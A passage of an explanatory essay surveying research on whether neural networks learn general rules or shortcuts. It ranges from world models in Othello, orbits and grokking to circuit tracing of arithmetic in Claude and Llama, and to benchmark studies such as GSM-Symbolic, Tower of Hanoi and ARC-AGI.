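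The networks that handled detours had trained on random routes and games. A shortest route never wanders off course, and a strong Othello player ignores most legal moves, so training data made up only of these leaves out the situations a detour creates. The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-route network and trained on about 40 times as much text. But the network trained on simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk network, and it did no better than the shortest-route network despite having 14 times as much text. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of text or the size of the network. For Othello, the effects of variety and amount are harder to separate, because the synthetic collection was also far larger than the tournament one.

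The study's main weakness is that its tests are so strict. The network fails the first test on a pair of histories if it treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently after the two. The random-walk network passed only half the time, yet it completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were subject to replacement, so its map was good enough for navigation despite being wrong in places.

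### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also discovers Newton's law, as astronomers did after Kepler described orbits as ellipses. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that each planet would stay where it was.

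Their test relies on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learner to prefer some answers over others when the data fit more than one. The simplest version uses Othello. The researchers label every board position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled games, and then test it on new games. Two games that reached the same board by different moves have the same label, so a network that learns in terms of boards should give them the same answer. Games that reached different boards should often get different answers. The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of random labels to measure how the network learns regardless of the particular labels.

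For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and its answers often varied between systems whose states were similar.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already computes gravity. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the network's answers on a larger set of simulated systems. It should have found that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Instead it found a different formula for each of five samples. In one of them,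 the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it might be impossible to work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each system in the test. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

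The test fails to detect some of what a network has learned, as the study's own Othello results show. On the measure of whether different boards get different answers, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.62 after learning the game but 0.84 when it started from random parameters. Yet when the researchers trained both versions to tell which colour had more discs, the version that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

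Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor, although any of them could have stated Newton's law. The test was small, and the models are now well behind the best, but it shows that a model can have read about a law without applying it where it is needed.

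### Kepler or Newton

In a footnote to *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan quotes a caution from two language models, GPT and Kimi, that the orbit study shows only that the network didn't learn the law, not that it couldn't. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found one reason for the failure in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. A transformer isn't told which tokens are neighbours, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the positions back out of its tokens, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. The network needed to measure distances to compute a force that depends on them.

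Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given only two positions therefore almost has to compute something like the force, while a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

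The probes found this difference. They measured how well a weighted sum of the activations matched the true quantities, with 1 as a perfect match. In networks given two positions, the match was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the shape of the ellipse. In networks given a hundred, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The networks given more positions also predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

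The long-memory networks didn't find Newton's law, but they did capture a principle, because an ellipse is the exact path of one planet round one star. That principle suited their task better than Newton's law, though it wouldn't carry over to a planet with two suns, whereas Newton's law would.

The reply has limits. Liu and colleagues kept the star's mass constant, which makes the force easier to learn. They relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier network had failed. They also had to know which quantities to look for. Still, they make a good case that the earlier result came from particular design choices and not because transformers in general can't represent gravity.

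### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raise a broader worry about how networks with identical outputs are organised inside, which they call the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces also interfere with things that should be separate. For example, a network with a fractured representation of addition might have one procedure for even numbers and another for odd ones. If the representation were also entangled, adjusting the even-number procedure might spoil the network's subtraction.

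Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures, and the results looked almost the same. But changing one parameter in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole image.

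This comparison doesn't establish much about large models. A network trained on one fixed picture gets no examples of a mouth moving, so its training doesn't reward treating the mouth as a unit. The bred networks descended from a long line of varied ancestors, and people kept the variants that changed in sensible ways. The difference may come from the variety of pictures the networks had to draw rather than from the training method. We don't yet know whether large models trained on billions of different examples are equally fractured.

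The hypothesis does explain why ordinary tests can miss a problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on everything a system observes but differ on what would happen if someone intervened. The taxi detours were such an intervention, and so is asking a model for forces after training it on positions.

### What decides whether a network finds the rule

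Nanda and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with different shares of the possible sums and different sizes of circle. All the runs in this table used weight decay.

| Numbers on the circle | Share of sums in training | Training sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,277–2,554 | Memorised, with no jump in 40,000 passes |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | Found the rule late |
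| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Found the rule at once |
| 53 | 30% | 843 | Found the rule only with a stronger penalty |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,040–16,080 | Memorised only |
| 401 | 20–30% | 32,160–48,240 | Found the rule at once |

A memorised list grows with every sum in the training data, while the trigonometric method stays the same size. Weight decay favours whatever fits the data with smaller parameters, so with enough data it favours the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the late jump to this difference in efficiency between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The difference would also explain the circle of 53, where the list is so short that the network keeps memorising unless weight decay is stronger. The number of examples isn't the only factor, though, since 3,831 sums were enough on the circle of 113 but 16,080 were too few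 on the circle of 401.

Longer training helps only under some conditions. After 5,000 passes in the main addition experiment, the network still looked as if it could only memorise, but it found the rule with more training. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, it never found the rule however long it trained. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on too little data, the networks' internal map of positions first improved with training and then got worse.

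Network size mattered less than data in these experiments. Liu and colleagues varied how many numbers a network used to represent each position, and found little benefit beyond about eight. Reducing the number of bins helped far more. By their fitted formula, doubling the bins requires a little over twice as much data for an equally good map. A network must be large enough to represent the rule, but the rules in these worlds don't require a large one.

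The easiest fit also depends on what is scored during training. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to write out the whole board. The network often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Its earlier training had scored only the moves, so it had kept enough of the board to get those right.

Developers can also restrict a network to make shortcuts harder to use. Liu and colleagues limited a network to two past positions. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a similar approach to modular addition, which restricts the network's design so that it is less able to memorise. But developers have to know something about the rule to choose the right restriction. For most of what language models learn, nobody does, so developers have to rely on varied data to make the shortcuts fail.

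## What has been found inside large language models?

Researchers have looked inside large language models to see how they add, because the rule for addition is well known and any good model can add short numbers. They have traced simple reasoning and planning in much the same way.

### How researchers trace a computation

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then thousands of units called neurons process the information at each token. Researchers can read the value of every neuron, but they learn little from the values alone because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

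*Activation patching* is one way to find which parts of a model help produce its answer. It copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher records the model's activations on "21 + 17 =", then runs it on "226 − 68 =" and overwrites one part's activations with the recorded values. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that part helps produce the answer.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious method from the AI company Anthropic. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of many more units, called *features*, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active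 on an average token. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Removing the weak contributions leaves a diagram of the main routes from prompt to answer.

The diagram describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. So the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

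The method leaves a lot out. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence. Each diagram therefore includes correction terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers also take the attention patterns as given, so a diagram shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, which come from that quarter, are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist but don't show how common they are.

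### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to study how four language models do arithmetic, and concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models neither follow a general method nor recall answers from memory. In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers could sort 91% of these neurons into types by the simple numerical patterns they respond to. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder.

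No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 165 and another favours answers that end in 8. Only 158 fits both. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and work in no particular order.

They tested this account by switching neurons off. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Disabling neurons of several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number that applied to other problems. When Llama3-8B got an answer wrong, it had enough relevant rules, but they didn't promote the right answer strongly enough.

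The researchers also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. Its rules had built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. By contrast, the small network that learned modular addition first memorised sums and then switched to a trigonometric method.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another path works out the last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

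The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as the school method does, but nothing in the diagram carries a 1. Instead, the size path estimates the whole sum, which makes carrying unnecessary. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the right one, and here the estimate is off by 3. This is easy for two-digit numbers, because their sum is never more than 198. For ten-digit numbers, the same method would need an estimate accurate to within 5 in several billion. A model that adds long numbers correctly must do something else, such as handling the digits in groups and passing carries between them. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also describes an account in which mistakes on ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry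 signal over the boundary between two digits.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the two paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the diagram doesn't predict everything.

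When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing shows that it hadn't used this school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but having learned to add through adjustments that made correct answers more likely. The model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism. However, the tracing covers only sums that the model answers at once, and a model that can state the school method can also follow it column by column by writing out its working.

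### Is this a principle or a shortcut?

Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary arithmetic problems, where a shortcut tied to how those problems look would stop working. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

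Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this kind of reuse much more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle, much as the small modular-addition network would.

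The evidence comes from copying internal activity from one problem into another. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", and such transplants worked about as often as Llama normally answers these questions correctly. When they copied the sum from a month question into a plain addition problem, Llama answered 14. They also copied from month questions that Llama had got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. The correct sum (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of those transplants, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

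Llama represents a sum as a position on each of several clocks, which have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The number 14 is at position 0 on the clock with two positions, at 4 on the clocks with five and ten, and at 14 on the larger ones. The large clocks give the approximate size and the small ones make it precise. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that compute these positions. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours.

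A neuron that responds to even sums is a rule of thumb on its own, but it is also the clock with two positions, and the clocks together specify the sum. The bag of heuristics and the clocks are therefore partly descriptions of the same thing at different scales. But Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and found rules that the clocks don't explain, and Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku, such as one for sums that start with 9, that don't fit the clock description either.

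The mechanism is between a principle and a shortcut. It works for pairs of numbers the model has never seen together, and it carries over to problems that don't look like arithmetic. But its precision is limited, and unlike the carrying rule, it doesn't extend to arbitrarily long numbers. Even on short sums, Llama got one problem in twenty wrong.

It is less clear how general these results are. Feucht and colleagues studied one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all develop clock-like representations of numbers, but that in models trained only on addition, whether these representations appear depends on how numbers are split into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that all the models they studied read several digits as one token, whereas the school method needs the digits separately. A model that reads one digit at a time might well add differently.

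### A middle step and a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The diagram showed a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test the chain, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and the memorised one.

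Their example of planning is a rhyming couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it" and Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although a model that produces one word at a time could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with that word. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method misses some plans.

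### Swapping the middle step in newer models

These were individual cases in one small model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, tests middle steps on a larger scale in three Claude models from 2025. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged over a thousand prompts so that the pattern for "spider" would represent a general readiness to say "spider" and not the word's role in one sentence.

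Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one large language model answers 8. An internal pattern for "spider" appears partway through its layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this kind of swap with 50 factual prompts that each needed an unstated middle step.

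Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to work out the answer. If the swap changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

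The researchers also tested whether the word patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They built a separate representation of each middle step by averaging the activity from many prompts that implied it in different ways. Word patterns accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in this representation. They swapped that part and the remainder separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials | Answers that changed to match |
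|---|---|---|
| Middle step, Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| Middle step, Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Middle step, Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Only the word-pattern part of the middle step | 90 | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 90 | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the word patterns held fixed | 90 | 6% |
| One concept, across 16 kinds of question | 192 | 40% |

The last row bears most directly on memorised answers. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the same way for questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". If it had stored each answer about France separately, one swap could hardly have changed all three. But across the countries, animals, months and number words they tried, the swap worked in only 40% of trials, or 53% at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words.

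Other tasks don't use the word patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the researchers removed the most active word patterns throughout a text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

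This is the best evidence so far that large models can combine facts through general-purpose steps, but three in ten swaps failed even in the better models, and the basic method can only detect concepts that correspond to a single token. The prompts also concerned familiar facts, so the experiments don't show whether the same steps would work on problems unlike anything in the training data.

### How philosophers grade the evidence

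In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2026), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz sort findings like these into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. Haiku, for instance, uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A model has understanding of the state of the world if it tracks how things are and how they change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it uses a compact circuit in place of a list of separate facts, as the modular-addition network does.

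Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that models run such compact mechanisms alongside shortcuts, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin. This makes it harder to say whether a model "has" the principle, because it can contain the right mechanism and still answer from memory. If we find the mechanism on one prompt, we still don't know which route will determine the answer on the next.

Wu instead asks how far a finding about a representation justifies crediting a system with other abilities. Wu separates five claims: that the system tracks something, that it can apply what it has learned, that it can learn a new rule from a description, that it can learn one from examples, and that it keeps and reuses what it learns. Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the next. Suppose a system knows that a device belongs to a certain category if it has a trigger and a charge. It may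 classify every possible device correctly but still be unable to learn from labelled examples that a second category also admits devices with a gate instead of a trigger.

By this standard, the 28 neurons in Llama support a fairly strong claim about application. Wu allows that a well-established mechanism can justify crediting a system with untested uses within the mechanism's range. The neurons are not evidence either way on whether Llama could work out an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic from examples.

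Gilestro is more concerned with critics who dismiss a performance because of the process behind it. He thinks a single objection of this kind can be fair, but that critics should say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and that this standard should be testable and one they would also accept for a human or an animal. "It only uses heuristics" often fails the last condition, since many people add 36 and 59 in their heads by starting with a rough total and then fixing the last digit, and we still say they can add. The objection becomes useful when it predicts where the heuristics will fail, for example that estimating the size of a sum will go wrong for long numbers.

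### Is the mechanism already known?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel reject the idea that artificial neural networks are a mystery. They argue that researchers know the structure of these networks because they built them, and also know what the networks are for and what function they are supposed to approximate. Each unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They ask why, if we understand one unit, we wouldn't understand thousands. But they think we don't understand the data that a network stores in compressed form.

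The usual reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system: the task it performs, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues are right that we know the task and the parts, but we also need to know the procedure to predict where a system will fail. A lookup table, the five-column shortcut and the carrying method can all perform the same task on the same chip, yet they fail on different sums.

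Understanding individual units isn't enough to understand a network, because units in combination can do things that one can't. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a unit that takes a weighted sum of information about two numbers and responds when the total is high enough. This unit can't pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the two correct pairs and the two wrong ones contain the same numbers in the same positions and so have the same combined total. A network therefore needs an intermediate step, which is why Haiku has features for particular pairs of digits between its features for single numbers and its features for sums.

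A network fitted to correlations can still contain a procedure. Guest and colleagues also write that networks "can only but provide correlations", which may fairly describe what a network receives from its training text. But when Feucht and colleagues changed the sum inside Llama, the model answered with a different month, so the sum helps to cause the answer. A method for adding is also one way to compress many sums, so compressed data is not a clear alternative to a procedure.

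They are right that not knowing how a network produces its answers is no reason to think it has a mind, which enthusiasts often forget. But it isn't evidence for the builder claim either. Llama's developers know how to add, but they didn't know how Llama adds until somebody traced it.

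## Does performance hold when the surface of a task changes?

Tracing a mechanism inside a model takes a lot of work and covers only a few prompts at a time, but researchers can also learn something from the model's answers alone. They keep the principle of a task the same, change the wording, the numbers or the setting, and see whether the score falls. In the same way, a teacher can change the numbers in an addition test to see whether pupils have learned to carry or have memorised last year's answers.

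Changing the surface of a task exposes a shortcut only if the change affects something the shortcut relies on. The five-column shortcut for addition would still work with new wording and almost any new digits, so a steady score rules out some shortcuts but not others. A falling score can also mislead, because the new version may be longer, harder or less clear.

### Shortcuts in early language models

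In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog can bark", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, "Can the dog bark?" The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark has slept", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark has slept?" The networks learned the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary, as Futrell and Mahowald recount in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), though some versions leaned towards the grammatical rule.

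Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained transformers on the same sentences. The networks learned the grammatical rule when they had to predict every word, not just the question. The data were consistent with both rules, and which one the networks learned depended on the training task.

McCoy and colleagues' better-known study, from 2019, tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't imply that the actor danced. Google's BERT, then among the best language models, was right about 84% of the time on the standard test. On sentences built so that shared words pointed to the wrong answer, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Relying on shared words had worked on the standard test because it contained very few such sentences. Adding some to the training data largely fixed the problem,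 and models pretrained on more text also did better.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems, published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but they might have seen some of those questions in training. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) they reported that nearly all of about 25 models did worse on the new versions, and that changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point, while some small models lost up to nine.

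The study also emphasized how widely each model's score varied across the 50 sets. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model gets 90% of such questions right, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points, so its scores on 50 sets could easily span a dozen points.

Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems had a more troubling effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Scores fell by about 65 points for a small model from Microsoft, 32 for GPT-4o and 17 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

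The models seem to have used a rule of thumb that every number in a school problem matters. Children use it too. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. The rule is a shortcut for children as well, but those who use it can clearly still learn arithmetic properly later. O1-preview's smaller drop in performance suggests that models can also improve.

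### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can test a person's grasp of a subject with a few questions because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model misunderstands things in ways no person would, it could pass the exam without understanding the concepts it tests.

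"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The paper then measured how often models failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale from 0 (no failures) to 1 (no better than guessing). The average was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for writing or editing them. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

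Rhyme is especially hard for models because they receive tokens and never hear sounds, but this doesn't explain their errors in game theory. A more likely explanation is that models learn to state a rule from one part of their training and to apply it from another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition after using a different one. A correct definition is therefore weak evidence that a model will use the concept. All seven models in the study are now well behind the best, so it can't show how large the gap between defining and using concepts is today.

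### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short method works for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. This makes the puzzle attractive for testing, because adding discs lengthens the solution without changing the principle.

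In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on moderately hard versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on harder ones. Near that point, they wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

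Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later described as partly a joke and admitted contained mistakes. He pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of one of the other puzzles, which asks how pairs of people can cross a river under certain restrictions. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen also pointed out that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one that worked.

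The output limit explains only part of the collapse. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle, but the models were already failing at about ten discs. Occasional errors may explain more of it. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error, even if it knows the method. On the other hand, the program Lawsen asked for appears in many textbooks, so writing it doesn't show that a model worked out the method.

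Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the method, so it didn't have to discover the principle itself. They then asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The limit the Apple team had found therefore came from one way of using the models and wasn't evidence that they lacked the principle.

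Other critics have set questions with no clear answer. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer to one they discuss. In it, "glart" can mean either a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and the model has to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical.

### Instructions that go against habit

People often use the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, to mean that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this idea with instructions whose correct results look wrong as ordinary text. They described invented languages to five models without giving example outputs and collected 50 answers from each model for every set of rules.

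One experiment used pairs of letters that are very rare in English, such as "qw". If the prompts for an ordinary story and for a story in a language made of these pairs both listed the pairs, a model that merely echoed its prompt would use them about equally often in both stories. The table gives the typical share of rare pairs in three models' stories, excluding any surrounding commentary.

| Model | English story, pairs not listed | English story, pairs listed | Story in the invented language |
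|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The list had a slight effect by itself, but the instruction had an enormous one.

In a harder experiment, the models had to translate between two invented languages using about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying the endings gave the wrong tenses. All five models' answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and Qwen's sometimes matched it exactly. In another version, the answers consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's typical score was 0.65, GPT-4o's was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were zero.

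These results are hard to explain by word statistics alone, since the correct answers are very unlike anything people write. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Futrell and Mahowald similarly argue that training on strings of words doesn't limit a network to facts about strings, any more than learning a language from sound limits people to facts about sound.

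Still, familiar surfaces helped the models a great deal. Most did worse on the invented language with one main rule than on English with two or three odd rules added. Llama, the only base model, didn't reliably use more rare pairs when instructed to write in the invented language than when the prompt only listed the pairs. The study's evidence is therefore weakest on pretraining alone, where the parrot comparison seems most apt. The study also used older models, so its results are a minimum for what current systems can do.

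### Puzzles with new rules

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to go further than changing the surface of a known task, by giving every puzzle its own rule for the system to find. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and give it the colour of the dot in the corner. The system then applies the rule to a new grid. This tests the ability that Wu's hypothetical mapmaker has and the map user lacks.

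Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but not on the hidden ones it had to solve.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with more complicated rules. The paper that introduced it in May 2025 gave o3's score as 3%. The best entry in that year's public competition scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

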